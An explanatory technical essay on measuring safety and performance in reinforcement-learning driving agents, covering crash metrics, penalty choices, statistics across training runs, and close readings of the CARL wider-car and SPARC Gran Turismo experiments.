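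$$\text{cost return} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t} c_{i,t}, \qquad \text{cost regret} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i,t} c_{i,t}$$

Cost return is a policy's average cost per episode during evaluation. Cost regret covers every step of training, so it includes early mistakes even if the agent ends up safe. This makes cost regret the right measure for adaptation on a road.

A cost that is added at every unsafe step also depends on how long the unsafe behaviour lasts. A car that scrapes along a kerb for 30 steps incurs 30 times the cost of one that touches it for one step. If touching the kerb at high speed is the main danger, this cost can wrongly rank a long, slow scrape as worse than a brief, fast touch.

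Benchmarks need a limit on acceptable cost. The benchmark *CRAX* (2026) classes an algorithm as safe in a task if its cost is below 25. Such a limit suits a robot that brushes against clutter, but it would be unacceptable for collisions with pedestrians. *SB-TRPO* (2025) sets the limit at zero for the rival algorithms in its experiments.

### When a crash ends the episode

If a crash ends the episode, an agent can record at most one crash per episode, however badly it drives. Suppose the car in the example could continue after a crash, and the fast agent touched the boundary three times in each of its five bad episodes. It would then cover the full 200 m with 15 touches, or 13 m per touch instead of 30 m per crash, even though its driving is equally poor in both tests.

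*OmniSafe* (2023), a software library for safe reinforcement learning, includes algorithms that end an episode once the cost exceeds the limit. Their reported cost is exactly 25.00, whether the agent would otherwise have reached a cost of 30 or 900.

For the driving task in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the same appendix caption gives a maximum of 30 catastrophes, one for each of five test drives at each of six points. The main text instead describes ten adaptation episodes of one drive each, so a reader can't convert the totals into crashes per episode without deciding which description applies.

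The cap visibly affected results in another of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, balancing a pole on a cart. With the longest poles, nearly every method failed in nearly every episode, so the failure counts were almost equal. Their method still earned more reward because it kept the pole up longer. When failure counts are close to the cap, the time or distance before the first failure is more informative.

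Early termination also limits how much of the route the agent encounters. If an agent always crashes at the first corner, its distance per crash reflects only its driving up to that corner.

Ending the episode at a crash can even improve the agent's reward. Under the right turn's distance penalty, a car that stays 2 units from the goal and crashes after 5 steps receives a total of −10, while one that waits at the same distance for 25 steps receives −50. The car that crashes therefore scores higher unless the simulator adds a penalty for the crash.

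### Safe because it does not move

An agent that leaves the car parked never crashes. The table adds one to the example, with the other two agents' results.

| Measure | Fast | Careful | Parked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score before adaptation | 10 | 30 | 0 |
| Episodes to a score of 60 | 3 | 7 | Never |
| Episodes until the score stays at 60 or above | 10 | 7 | Never |
| Total score | 540 | 500 | 0 |
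| Best score | 95 | 75 | 0 |
| Average of last three scores | 71.7 | 70.0 | 0 |
| Crashes | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Crashes in the first three episodes | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Distance per crash | 30 m | 190 m | Undefined |

An agent that stays parked has the best crash count but is useless as a driver. Zhang and colleagues encountered a less extreme case when they adjusted how readily their agent treated a movement as dangerous. At the most cautious of three settings, the agent often refused to make the right turn. It sometimes hit other boundaries that it had not encountered in training, so caution did not guarantee fewer collisions.

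One remedy is to count stopping as a failure. In the racing tests of Remonda and colleagues, a car fails if it leaves the track or stalls. A car can then no longer score well by standing still, but a harmless stop counts as much as leaving the track at full speed. On a public road, a stop may be harmless or dangerous depending on where it happens, so it is better to count stops separately from other failures.

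### Reporting reward and failures together

One way to combine the two goals is to subtract a penalty for each crash from the total score. With a penalty of $\lambda$ points, the fast agent gets $540 - 5\lambda$ and the careful agent gets $500 - \lambda$. They tie at $\lambda = 10$, and the careful agent ranks higher with any larger penalty, so the ranking depends on the penalty chosen.

A fixed fine has a similar problem during training. VentureBeat (2019) quotes OpenAI's example of an agent that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. If the trips pay well enough, the agent may accept many collisions. OpenAI instead proposes choosing an acceptable collision rate and adjusting the fine during training until the agent meets it.

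Results can be reported in the same way. *CRAX* gives a "win" to the algorithm with the highest reward among those that keep the cost below the limit, and also lists the percentage of tasks in which each algorithm was safe. If the limit in the example were two crashes in ten episodes, the careful agent and the parked agent would both qualify, and the careful agent would win because its reward is higher.

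Results are simpler to read when the success rate and failure rate are shown side by side. The fast agent completes 50% of its turns and crashes in 50%, the careful agent completes 90% and crashes in 10%, and the parked agent has 0% for both. Both rates are needed because an episode can end without a success or a crash, for example when time runs out.

One agent *dominates* another if it is at least as good on both reward and safety and better on one of them, and no choice of safety penalty can then reverse their order. *SB-TRPO* greys out the dominated results in its table, leaving only the real trade-offs. In the example, none of the three agents is dominated on total score and crash count, but the careful agent dominates the fast one on success rate and crash rate because it is better on both.

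A curve of reward against cumulative crashes shows the best score an agent reached by the time it had crashed a given number of times. The fast agent crashes in each of its first two episodes, so its best score before the second crash is 10. The careful agent reaches 75 with only one crash in the whole test. An operator who would tolerate four crashes could get 95 from the fast agent, but one who would tolerate only a single crash would do better with the careful agent.

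### Runs that never finish

An agent that never finishes has no lap time or time to threshold. Leaving such runs out favours agents that fail on the hardest cars, because only their results on easier cars remain. To handle this, Grooten and colleagues divide each lap time by the game's built-in driver's time and assign a ratio of 2.0 to any car that doesn't complete a lap. They call average lap time a biased metric and also report the share of cars that finished.

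The size of the penalty strongly affects the reported average. If a share $s$ of the cars finish, with an average ratio of $x$, the reported average is $sx + 2(1 - s)$, which can be solved for $x$. The table gives $x$ for unseen cars on one track, Grand Valley, for the four methods that receive no description of the car. RMA is an earlier adaptation method, and SPARC is Grooten and colleagues' own method.

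| Method | Cars that finished | Average ratio with the penalty | Average ratio for finished cars only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPARC | 98.06% | 1.049 | 1.030 |
| RMA | 97.09% | 1.056 | 1.028 |
| Current observation only | 95.15% | 1.064 | 1.016 |
| Observation and recent history | 92.56% | 1.083 | 1.009 |

A lower ratio means faster driving, and removing the penalty reverses the order of all four methods. SPARC then ranks last, but this doesn't show that it drives slowest, because the four averages in the last column cover different sets of cars, and SPARC's probably includes difficult cars that the other methods failed to finish with. SPARC ranks first with any penalty above about 1.5, so its lead doesn't depend on the exact choice of 2.0. Comparing only the cars that every method finished with would separate speed from reliability.

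Remonda and colleagues report best lap times, writing "Fail" where a method completes no lap and giving no average for any method with a failure. This avoids an arbitrary penalty but leaves those methods without a single figure to compare. For time to threshold, the median often works better than the mean. If four of five training runs reach the threshold after 3, 4, 4 and 5 episodes and the fifth never does, the median is 4 whatever number stands in for "never". The mean is 5.4 if "never" counts as 11 episodes and 23.2 if it counts as 100.

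### Differences between trainings

Two training runs of the same agent can produce a good driver and a poor one, so an experimenter has to repeat the training to measure this variation. Testing one trained agent many times gives a precise score for that agent but little information about what another training run would produce.

Suppose that the average scores of different trainings have a standard deviation of 10 points, and that the scores of individual episodes vary around each agent's average with a standard deviation of 20. With $n$ trainings and $m$ test episodes for each, the standard error of the overall average is

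$$\sqrt{\frac{10^2}{n} + \frac{20^2}{nm}}$$

Three trainings with 100 episodes each give a standard error of 5.9 points. Wrongly treating the 300 episodes as independent would give about 1.3. Increasing the episodes per training to 10,000 lowers the correct standard error only to 5.8, whereas splitting the original 300 episodes across ten trainings lowers it to 3.4. Repeated tests of one agent are enough to decide whether to deploy that particular set of weights, but not to show that a training method produces safe drivers.

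Agarwal and colleagues demonstrated the problem by training each of five algorithms 100 times on each of the 26 Atari games and scoring each training run by its average over 100 test episodes. They then drew small samples of runs, as a typical experiment would, and found that the median score varied widely between samples. Published scores had ranked one algorithm above another that may be better. They needed about 50 to 100 runs to reduce the uncertainty in the median to an acceptable level, whereas published comparisons commonly use 3 to 10.

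They recommend the *interquartile mean*, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. A plain mean can depend heavily on one result. For example, in Remonda and colleagues' racing tests, an easy oval raises the best method's average distance per failure to 282 miles, although none of its other results exceeds 69 miles. The interquartile mean is less affected by such outliers and uses more of the data than the median.

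For crashes, however, the outlier may be the most important result. Suppose agents from eight training runs crash 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 9 times in ten episodes. The mean is 2, but the interquartile mean is 1.25 because it discards the agent that crashed nine times. Agarwal and colleagues also recommend plotting the share of runs that score above each possible value, which works for crash counts too. In the example, 75% of the agents crash at least once and 12.5% crash more than twice.

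Researchers show the uncertainty in an average with a *bootstrap* interval. A computer draws a new sample of the same size from the recorded scores, with replacement, so some scores can appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates the average of this sample and repeats the process many times. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of these averages. In a *stratified* bootstrap, the computer resamples each task separately, so every task keeps its weight in the average. *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) uses 50,000 such samples with three training runs per game.

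In Agarwal and colleagues' tests, these intervals were too narrow with three training runs and reliable with about ten or more. Zhang and colleagues used ten seeds, while the racing experiments by Grooten and colleagues and by Remonda and colleagues used three.

For vehicle tests, the bootstrap should instead resample whole training runs, keeping each run's scores on every car together. Agarwal and colleagues trained a separate agent for each game, so the scores on different games were independent. In a vehicle test, one trained agent often drives all the test cars, and a poor driver scores lower in all of them. Three agents tested on 100 cars give 300 scores but only three independent training runs, so resampling each car's scores separately would make the confidence interval too narrow.

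## Adapting to a wider car in a small simulator

Zhang and colleagues modelled their experiment on an experienced driver in an unfamiliar rental car. She doesn't yet know how wide the car is or how it responds to steering, so she drives slowly and takes corners wide. Within minutes she is driving normally. They call the equivalent problem for a learning agent *safety-critical adaptation*. The agent trains in the source environments and then has a few episodes to improve in the target environment, where a crash ends the episode. Their method, Cautious Adaptation in RL (CARL), trains the agent without caution, then makes it cautious in the target environment.

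### One corner and six widths

The driving task is the right turn described earlier, in a modified copy of the robot-car simulator gym-duckietown. Before each training episode, the experimenters drew the car's width at random from 0.05 up to, but not including, 0.1 in the simulator's units. They then tested adaptation at widths of 0.075, 0.1, 0.125, 0.15, 0.175 and 0.20. The smallest of these is in the middle of the training range, and the largest is twice the range's upper limit. The agent never receives the width as an input.

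As noted earlier, Zhang and colleagues' plots suggest that a wider car in this simulator also moves differently. The README of their code repository, *Cautious Adaptation for RL in Safety-Critical Settings*, doesn't settle the matter, because it mentions the modified simulator without listing the modifications. A two-wheeled robot turns by driving its wheels at different speeds. With the wheels a distance $W$ apart, its turning rate is

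$$\omega = \frac{v_{\text{right}} - v_{\text{left}}}{W}$$

If widening the car also moves the wheels apart, doubling $W$ halves the turning rate at the same wheel speeds, so the car runs towards the outside of the corner. In that case, data from the new car can correct the agent's dynamics model. If only the body gets wider, any improvement has to come from better predictions of where the car touches the boundary. An experimenter could separate the two effects by testing a wide body on closely spaced wheels and a narrow body on widely spaced ones.

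### Training without caution

CARL builds on PETS, the planner described earlier. For driving, it uses five networks, each with four hidden layers of 200 units. The version of CARL that predicts crashes gives each network an extra output for the probability that the next state is a catastrophe.

Training starts with two drives under random commands. In each of the next 100 rounds, the simulator draws a new car width, the networks train on all the data so far, and the car attempts the turn while the simulator records each movement and whether the resulting state was unsafe. At every step, the planner samples 400 sequences of 25 actions, keeps the best 40 and samples new ones around them. The planner maximises the ordinary average reward throughout training, so the agent learns where the boundary is by hitting it.

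The data come from cars of many widths, so the same command from the same state can lead to different results. Each network represents this as a spread in its predictions. Zhang and colleagues call the spread epistemic uncertainty, since knowing the width would remove it, but it is a poor indicator that a car is unfamiliar. The networks' inputs are position, velocity, steering angle and the planned action, and these can be identical in a 0.075 car and a 0.20 car. The predictions for the 0.20 car are therefore no less certain until the agent has gathered data in it. CARL acts cautiously because the experimenter decides that the target environment has begun.

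### Two kinds of caution

The first version, CARL (Reward), plans for the worst of the imagined drives. It replaces the average reward $R(A)$ of an action sequence $A$ with

$$R_\gamma(A) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i:\, r^i \le v_{100-\gamma}(r)} r^i$$

where $v_k(r)$ is the $k$th percentile of the rewards $r^1, \dots, r^N$ from the imagined drives. At $\gamma = 0$ every drive counts. At $\gamma = 50$, the setting in the experiments, only the worst half does.

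Suppose cutting the corner gives imagined rewards of 80, 70, −40 and −50, while a wide turn gives 20, 10, 0 and −10. The ordinary averages are 15 and 5, so a standard planner cuts the corner. With $\gamma = 50$, the scores are −22.5 and −2.5, so the planner takes the wide turn.

This version needs no information about which states are unsafe, but it avoids a crash only if the crash lowers the reward. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a car that puts its wheels on the kerb to get round a corner faster, which may earn a high reward. Their second version, CARL (State), therefore penalises predicted catastrophes directly:

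$$R_\lambda(A) = R(A) - \lambda g(A)$$

The planner computes $g(A)$ by finding, at each step of the plan, the share of networks whose predicted crash probability exceeds a threshold $\beta$, then adding up these shares. The table shows this calculation for an invented four-step plan with five networks and $\beta = 0.5$, the value used in the main experiments.

| Step | Crash probabilities from the five networks | Networks above 0.5 | Share |
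|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05, 0.10, 0.02, 0.08, 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.30, 0.55, 0.20, 0.45, 0.10 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.60, 0.80, 0.40, 0.55, 0.35 | 3 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.45, 0.70, 0.30, 0.52, 0.20 | 2 | 0.4 |

The shares add up to $g(A) = 1.2$. Because $g(A)$ can exceed 1, it isn't the probability that the plan ends in a crash, and is closer to an expected number of unsafe steps. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.25 doubles $g(A)$ to 2.4, and raising $\beta$ to 0.75 reduces $g(A)$ to 0.2.

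The paper's appendix defines $g(A)$ this way, but the main text describes it as a sum of average probabilities, which gives 1.35 for the same plan. The two definitions differ most for moderate risks. If all five networks predict a 40% chance of a crash at every step, averaging adds 0.4 per step, while the threshold method adds nothing.

The penalty weight $\lambda$ is 10,000 times the number of networks, so each warning, meaning one network exceeding the threshold at one step, subtracts 10,000 points from the plan's score. The example plan loses 60,000 points, while reaching the goal adds only 100. For the distance penalty to matter as much as one warning over 25 steps, the car would have to be 400 units further from the goal at every step, in a simulator where the widest car measures 0.2 units. In practice, the planner minimises the number of warnings and uses the reward to choose between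 plans that tie. Zhang and colleagues derive the penalty from a constrained problem, in which the agent maximises reward while keeping the summed crash probabilities below a limit. With a penalty this large, the agent accepts no warnings if it can find a plan without any.

### Learning from the new car

In the target environment, the agent adds its new experience to the old data and continues to train on both. Zhang and colleagues found that keeping the old data made adaptation more stable. However, keeping the old data also makes the new data a smaller share of the total. After 102 drives in narrow cars, one full drive in the wide car makes up about 1% of the data, and ten make up about 9%. Crashes in the wide car reduce these shares further by cutting drives short.

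It is unclear whether the crash predictor also learns from the new car. The pseudocode for adaptation updates only the dynamics model, but in the appendix the crash probability is an output of the same networks. This matters because the predictor was trained only on narrow cars.

Suppose that a car drives parallel to the boundary and its centre comes within a distance $d$ of it. A car of width $w$ touches if $d < w/2$. If cars of all training widths come this close equally often, a perfect predictor that doesn't know the width gives a crash probability of

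$$p(d) = \frac{0.10 - 2d}{0.05}, \qquad 0.025 \le d \le 0.05$$

The probability is 1 at smaller distances and 0 at larger ones, so each threshold keeps the car's centre a certain distance from the boundary.

| Threshold $\beta$ | Distance kept from the boundary | Widest car that this protects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.044 | 0.0875 |
| 0.5 | 0.0375 | 0.075 |
| 0.75 | 0.031 | 0.0625 |

The 0.20 car needs a distance of 0.10, more than twice what the most cautious setting provides. If CARL protects this car, it must do so through something other than an accurate crash predictor. Zhang and colleagues' plots suggest that the networks may blur the edge of the danger zone over a wider strip, with crash probabilities rising as the car approaches the boundary. Uncertainty about the path may also place some imagined positions too close to the edge, and the predictor may learn from crashes in the wide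 car. If blurring provides most of the protection, training the predictor more thoroughly on narrow cars could make the agent less safe in a wide one.

### The rival methods and their training

Zhang and colleagues planned to compare CARL with three other methods on driving, but completed only two of the comparisons. The method most similar to CARL, MB + Finetune, uses the same kind of networks, number of training episodes and fine-tuning, but always plans for the highest average reward. The README shows that it runs with catastrophe prediction turned off. CARL (State) therefore differs from it both by planning cautiously and by learning from labels that mark unsafe states. CARL (Reward) does not use these labels either, so comparing it with MB + Finetune isolates the effect of pessimism about reward.

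Robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL) trains a model-free policy while a second agent learns to disturb it. For driving, the second agent perturbs the motor torques. RARL needed more data to train well, so the experimenters gave one version about 200 training episodes and another about 2,000, which is 2 and 20 times the 100 used for CARL.

PPO-MAML uses meta-learning, which aims to find initial weights that a few updates can adapt to a new environment. Zhang and colleagues gave it 1,500 times as many training episodes as CARL on the cart-pole and a simulated running robot. On the cart-pole, that was about 75,000 episodes. They left it out of the driving comparison because it never trained stably on that task. They conclude that CARL outperforms baselines "including metalearning and robust RL on four control tasks", but their meta-learning results cover only two of those tasks.

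The experiment also lacks a simpler baseline, an ordinary planner that treats every car as if it were 0.20 wide. This planner would require only the width of the widest car it might have to drive. If it did as well as CARL (State), the experiment would support using a wider safety margin more than learned caution.

### Results by width

The paper presents the driving results as plots and descriptions without a table of values. The table below summarises the descriptions.

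| Method | Results as the car gets wider | Results at width 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| CARL (State) | Slightly lower reward inside the training range, then generally the fewest collisions | Highest reward, far fewer collisions |
| CARL (Reward) | Comparable with RARL with 20 times the training | Collides in nearly every episode |
| MB + Finetune | High reward and few collisions inside the range, then worse on both | Collides in nearly every episode |
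| RARL, 20 times the training | Competitive with both versions of CARL until the widest cars | Collides in nearly every episode |
| RARL, twice the training | Generally poor | Collides in nearly every episode, though its reward rises |

Caution reduces reward somewhat in familiar cars but helps in unfamiliar ones. An operator who knew that the new car was within the training range would have little reason for caution.

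At a width of 0.20, CARL (State) earns more reward than the others from the start, when it has learned little or nothing from the new car. This early lead is mostly zero-shot performance and probably comes from the change in planning. Its collision rate also falls over the ten episodes, which is better evidence of adaptation. The experiment did not include an agent with the same caution but frozen weights, which would have shown how much the fine-tuning contributed.

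Zhang and colleagues infer that only CARL (State) can make the turn in the widest car, because the agent receives a positive reward only when it reaches the goal. However, each curve is an average over ten training runs, so it can be negative even when a run succeeds. If one run completes the turn with a score of 90 and the other nine score −20, the average is −9. The curves are also running maxima, so a single lucky turn can raise them.

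The researchers examined why caution helps by running the same network weights with and without the crash penalty at a width of 0.15 and comparing the drives frame by frame. The car clipped the corner without the penalty, but with it drove more slowly, took a wider turn and reached the goal. Because the weights were identical, the difference in behaviour must come from the planning, although a few illustrative drives can't show how often it occurs. In some drives, the cautious agent swung extremely wide, backed up and completed the turn. This is a success on an empty model road, but reversing in a junction could cause a different collision.

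Results on the other tasks also favored the state-based version. On the running robot with a disabled front foot, CARL (State) reached a reward of about 1,400 with the fewest falls onto its head, while MB + Finetune reached nearly 1,200 and CARL (Reward) reached 750. When a robot hand rotated two balls, CARL (State) dropped them less often than MB + Finetune at all six ball sizes, whereas CARL (Reward) dropped them more often. Pessimism about reward helped mainly on the cart-pole.

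### Too little and too much caution

The experimenters also tested CARL (State) with thresholds of 0.25 and 0.75. The less cautious agent, with $\beta = 0.75$, did best inside the training range and had the most boundary collisions as the car got wider.

The more cautious agent, with $\beta = 0.25$, did significantly worse than the other two. As mentioned earlier, it often refused to turn because it avoided any action that might lead to the boundary on the right. The penalty is so large that if every route round the corner triggers at least one warning, staying put scores better than any of them.

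The crash predictor evidently failed to flag the unfamiliar boundaries that this agent sometimes hit. A network whose training data includes no crashes in some part of the map may predict that the area is safe, and five networks trained on the same data can all make that mistake. Steering away from a known danger can then send the car towards a boundary that the networks missed.

An operator would have to choose the threshold before the new car's first drive. Zhang and colleagues describe 0.5 as a heuristic choice, and they compared the three values in the same target environments they used for the main results. The comparison therefore shows that 0.5 worked well in those cars, but not how to choose a threshold for another vehicle.

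### Limits of the test

The whole driving experiment takes place at one corner without traffic. The original simulator, described in *Duckietown Environments for OpenAI Gym* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Golemo and colleagues, 2018), also included intersections, obstacles, pedestrians and other robot cars. Zhang and colleagues' agent receives its exact coordinates instead of camera images, so its crash predictor can simply learn which coordinates are dangerous on this map. If the corner were a metre further north, the predictor would still predict crashes at the old boundary. The results therefore cover only a new car on a familiar road, which is easier than a new car on a new road.

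All the out-of-distribution cars are wider than the training cars, whereas the cart-pole tests also included a pole shorter than any from training. Extra width suits a cautious agent because staying further from the edges is obviously the right response at every width. But a car with weak steering may have to start its turn earlier, and an agent that hesitates could start too late to make the turn.

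CARL (State) also depends on someone labelling the unsafe states during training. *Learning to Be Cautious* criticises embedding such task-specific safety information as error-prone and burdensome for designers, and instead proposes an agent that learns for itself when to be cautious. Labels for the edge of a road are easy to provide because the simulator detects contact automatically, but they would be harder to provide for dangers the designers hadn't anticipated.

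The crash totals are hard to interpret because the main text describes ten adaptation episodes, while the appendix describes six evaluations of five drives each. The two accounts would be consistent if the experimenters evaluated the agent once before adaptation and then after every second episode. The 30 evaluation drives could then be separate from the ten drives in which the agent learned, in which case the totals would leave out crashes during learning, which an operator would have to pay for. Five of the 30 drives would also come before any adaptation.

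### Whether an early crash can pay

A crash in the target environment stops the distance penalties, so crashing can score better than waiting, or even than completing the turn slowly. If the average distance to the goal is 1 unit, a car that crashes after 20 steps scores −20, while one that completes the turn in 130 steps scores 100 − 130 = −30.

Zhang and colleagues do not state a separate penalty for crashing in the driving task, although they mention a large negative reward for dropping a ball in the robot-hand task. They write that catastrophes during training on the car came "at detriment to the agent's reward", which could mean an explicit penalty or just the time the car loses at the boundary. In their cart-pole code, the planner adds 10,000 to the cost of an imagined drive for each step where it predicts a catastrophe. This steers the planner away from crashes without changing the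 score the experimenters record after a real crash.

CARL has little incentive to crash deliberately. Its networks learned from training episodes that continued after a crash, so its imagined drives also continue and keep accumulating distance penalties. A model-free method such as RARL is more likely to learn to crash, because it learns directly from the target rewards and could learn that ending an episode early reduces the total penalty. This may explain why, at a width of 0.20, the RARL agent with twice the training earned more reward as adaptation went on but still collided in nearly every episode. Alternatively, the agent may have been getting further round the corner before it crashed. Plotting the distance covered or the time to the first collision would distinguish these explanations.

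### Attempts to repeat the work

CARL-blog, a student project for a course at TU Berlin in the winter of 2022–23, reran a slightly modified version of the original code on the cart-pole task. It used the same range of training lengths and varied the strength of the caution. With one run per setting, it tried $\gamma$ values of 30, 50 and 70 for CARL (Reward) and multiplied the crash penalty by 0.5, 1 and 2 for CARL (State).

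| Pole length | CARL (State) | CARL (Reward) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | At most one failure during adaptation, none with the doubled penalty | All settings failed in the first episode |
| 1.5 | Failed in every episode, best reward about 123 | Failed in every episode, except that $\gamma = 70$ succeeded in the last and exceeded 190 |
| 2.0 | Failed in every episode | Failed in every episode |

At a length of 1.0, just outside the training range, the results support Zhang and colleagues' finding that the state-based version is safer. The general failure at the longer lengths also matches the original paper. Caution can delay failure in an environment far from training, but it doesn't enable the agent to balance the pole.

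The planner's arithmetic gives reason to doubt the student's conclusion that the penalty weight controls caution better than the threshold $\beta$. The project averaged over 20 imagined drives, so a single predicted failure at one step adds 10,000 / 20 = 500 to a plan's average penalty, while balancing the pole perfectly for all 25 steps gives a reward of only about 25. Halving the penalty still leaves 250. All three settings should therefore rank plans by the number of predicted failures first, and with one run per setting, chance could easily account for the differences between them.

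The strong result for $\gamma = 70$ may also be mislabelled. A higher $\gamma$ means more caution in the paper but less in the README's setting, where 100 means no caution. Only 50 gives the same result under both conventions. The project's account doesn't mention converting between them. If the student passed 70 to the program unchanged, the agent labelled as the most cautious was the least cautious, and the result would count against caution.

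No one appears to have published an independent replication of the driving result. The project at TU Berlin didn't attempt one. *Safe Deep Policy Adaptation* (Xiao, He and colleagues, 2024) tested safe adaptation on a physical remote-controlled car, but with a different method, so its results neither confirm nor contradict CARL's advantage in wide cars.

Repeating the original experiment has also become harder. The code dates from the time of Python 3.6, and the driving task has the display problem mentioned earlier. Duckietown's *OpenGL-based Gym Environment (legacy)* marks the original simulator package as obsolete and directs users to a replacement. Duckietown has also announced a dynamics model much closer to the physical robot, and suggests retraining agents developed with the old one. Running the test in the newer simulator would change the car's motion as well as the software, so a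 different result wouldn't necessarily mean the original was wrong. The closest repetition would use the original modified simulator, with more corners, a fixed-margin planner for comparison and a separate record of every crash during learning.

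## Driving unseen cars without retraining

The agents in Zhang and colleagues' experiment had ten episodes to get used to a wider car. An operator may want an agent that can handle a new car immediately, without practice drives or further training. Grooten and colleagues tested this in Gran Turismo 7, a detailed racing game. Their method, SPARC (single-phase adaptation for robust control), keeps the network's weights fixed and uses the agent's last 50 observations and actions to infer how the current car behaves.

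### A hundred unusual cars

The experimenters trained on about 400 of the most ordinary cars in the game's catalogue and tested on the roughly 100 that the isolation forest described earlier had marked as most unusual. The training set is varied, since the ordinary cars include a Mazda hatchback, a Lamborghini and a racing Lexus. The test cars include a tiny, over-responsive racing kart, a Toyota pickup much heavier than most of the training cars, and the Dodge Tomahawk, which is extremely fast and hard to control. The game also drew one of nine tyre types for each training episode, so grip varied too.

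The three tracks were Grand Valley (5.1 km of tarmac), the Nürburgring (25.4 km) and Catalunya Rallycross (1.1 km of dirt and tarmac). The agents trained separately for each track, so the test used an unseen car on a track they had trained on. Each training run took about six days on up to 20 PlayStation consoles, which helps explain why there are only three runs per method.

### Inferring the car from its recent behaviour

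Under the bicycle model from earlier, an agent could calculate the wheelbase, a hidden parameter, from a record of its recent speed, steering and rate of turn. At 10 m/s with the front wheels steered at 10 degrees, a car with a 2.5 m wheelbase turns at 40 degrees per second, and one with a 3.5 m wheelbase turns at 29. The agent could not tell a long wheelbase from a weak steering response, but it rarely needs to, because both require more steering.

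SPARC's network doesn't solve such equations explicitly. It receives the history

$$h_t = (o_{t-50}, \dots, o_{t-1},\; a_{t-50}, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

where $o$ is an observation and $a$ an action, and it learns which patterns in this record matter. Grooten and colleagues chose the length of 50 after trying others on simulated walking and running robots in wind, where both shorter and longer histories gave lower scores.

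A history only contains evidence about what the car has recently done. On a straight road, the two cars above behave identically, so the agent gets no evidence about the steering until the first bend, and none about the brakes until it brakes. If the agent acts ten times per second, 50 steps cover five seconds, and a straight that takes longer than that pushes the previous bend out of the history. SPARC also starts every episode with a history of zeros, so the agent has the least information about an unfamiliar car when it sets off.

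### Two phases or one

Kumar and colleagues introduced a way to train such a network for walking robots in 2021. Their method, Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA), has two phases. In the first, reinforcement learning trains an *expert* policy that has access to the true context $c$, such as the car's mass and width. Part of the policy's network, the context encoder $\psi$, turns $c$ into a list of numbers $z = \psi(c)$, and the rest maps $z$ and the current observation to an action.

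In the second phase, the expert's weights stay frozen while another network, the history adapter $\phi$, learns to produce the same list from the history alone. Training minimises the average squared difference between the two:

$$\mathcal{L}_\phi = \mathbb{E}\left[(\psi(c) - \phi(h))^2\right]$$

Suppose the encoding has only two numbers (Grooten and colleagues use 64). If the context encoder gives (0.8, −0.2) and the history adapter gives (0.5, 0.2), the squared errors are 0.09 and 0.16, and training adjusts the adapter to shrink them. The adapter doesn't have to recover every physical parameter. If the expert ignores the type of power source, for example, the encoding can leave it out. In the test, the adapter's output $\phi(h)$ replaces the context encoder's output $\psi(c)$, so the agent can drive a car without a description of it.

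SPARC uses the same loss but trains the expert and the adapter together, so the adapter has to match a context encoder that keeps changing as the expert improves. After each update, SPARC copies the expert's other layers into the policy that will drive in the test. The experimenter doesn't have to pick one version of the expert to freeze, as RMA requires. Grooten and colleagues believe that an adapter trained against a single frozen version can overfit to some kinds of car, although they didn't test this explanation separately.

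They did test which of the two policies should drive during training. In SPARC, it is the one that relies on history. If the expert drives instead, the training data come from a driver who knows the car, and include fewer of the situations that follow from misjudging it. On the Nürburgring, letting the history-based policy drive raised the share of unseen cars that finished a lap from 85.4 ± 1.1% to 89.0 ± 0.9%. On the other two tracks it made no difference to that share. (In all results from this paper, the figure after ± is the standard error across trainings.)

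### Results on the three tracks

Grooten and colleagues compared SPARC with RMA and three simpler agents. One receives only the current observation. Another also receives the history but never trains with the true description of the car. The third, called the Oracle, receives the current observation and the true description, even in the test. The first table shows the share of unseen cars in which each agent finished a lap.

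| Method | Grand Valley | Nürburgring | Catalunya Rallycross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current observation only | 95.15 ± 0.56% | 81.88 ± 1.17% | 100% |
| Observation and history | 92.56 ± 2.12% | 86.73 ± 1.29% | 99.33 ± 0.67% |
| RMA | 97.09 ± 1.12% | 77.99 ± 3.19% | 100% |
| SPARC | 98.06 ± 0.56% | 89.00 ± 0.86% | 100% |
| Oracle | 90.94 ± 2.27% | 89.64 ± 2.53% | 85.33 ± 5.81% |

The second gives the average lap time divided by that of the game's built-in driver, so a lower ratio is faster. Cars that didn't finish get the penalty ratio of 2.0.

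| Method | Grand Valley | Nürburgring | Catalunya Rallycross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current observation only | 1.064 ± 0.006 | 1.175 ± 0.013 | 0.956 ± 0.001 |
| Observation and history | 1.083 ± 0.020 | 1.120 ± 0.013 | 0.955 ± 0.007 |
| RMA | 1.056 ± 0.013 | 1.300 ± 0.031 | 0.967 ± 0.003 |
| SPARC | 1.049 ± 0.006 | 1.120 ± 0.008 | 0.963 ± 0.003 |
| Oracle | 1.135 ± 0.014 | 1.118 ± 0.022 | 1.135 ± 0.060 |

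Averaged over the three tracks, SPARC finishes with the most unseen cars, but it leads only on Grand Valley, and narrowly. The percentages there fit a test set of 103 cars, so SPARC failed with two on average and RMA with three, a difference too small to establish from three training runs. On the Nürburgring, the Oracle finishes with slightly more cars than SPARC, while the agent with plain history matches SPARC's lap-time ratio but finishes with about two fewer cars. On the rallycross track, both SPARC and the agent with only the current observation finish with every car, and SPARC is slightly slower.

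The best evidence for SPARC comes from comparing familiar and unseen cars on the Nürburgring. With familiar cars, SPARC and the observation-only agent both finished 95.87% of the time. With unseen cars, SPARC's completion rate fell by 7 percentage points and the other agent's by 14. Since they performed equally well with familiar cars, the gap is probably due to SPARC's handling of unfamiliar cars rather than to better driving in general. Unfamiliar cars don't fully explain RMA's poor result on this track, since it finished with only 88% of the familiar ones. Grooten and colleagues also trained RMA with a different reinforcement learning algorithm from the original, so its figures are for their version.

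### When the true description makes driving worse

The Oracle differs from the observation-only agent only in that it also receives a description of the car. The description helped on the Nürburgring, but on the other two tracks it lowered the share of unseen cars that finished, from 95% to 91% on one and from 100% to 85% on the other.

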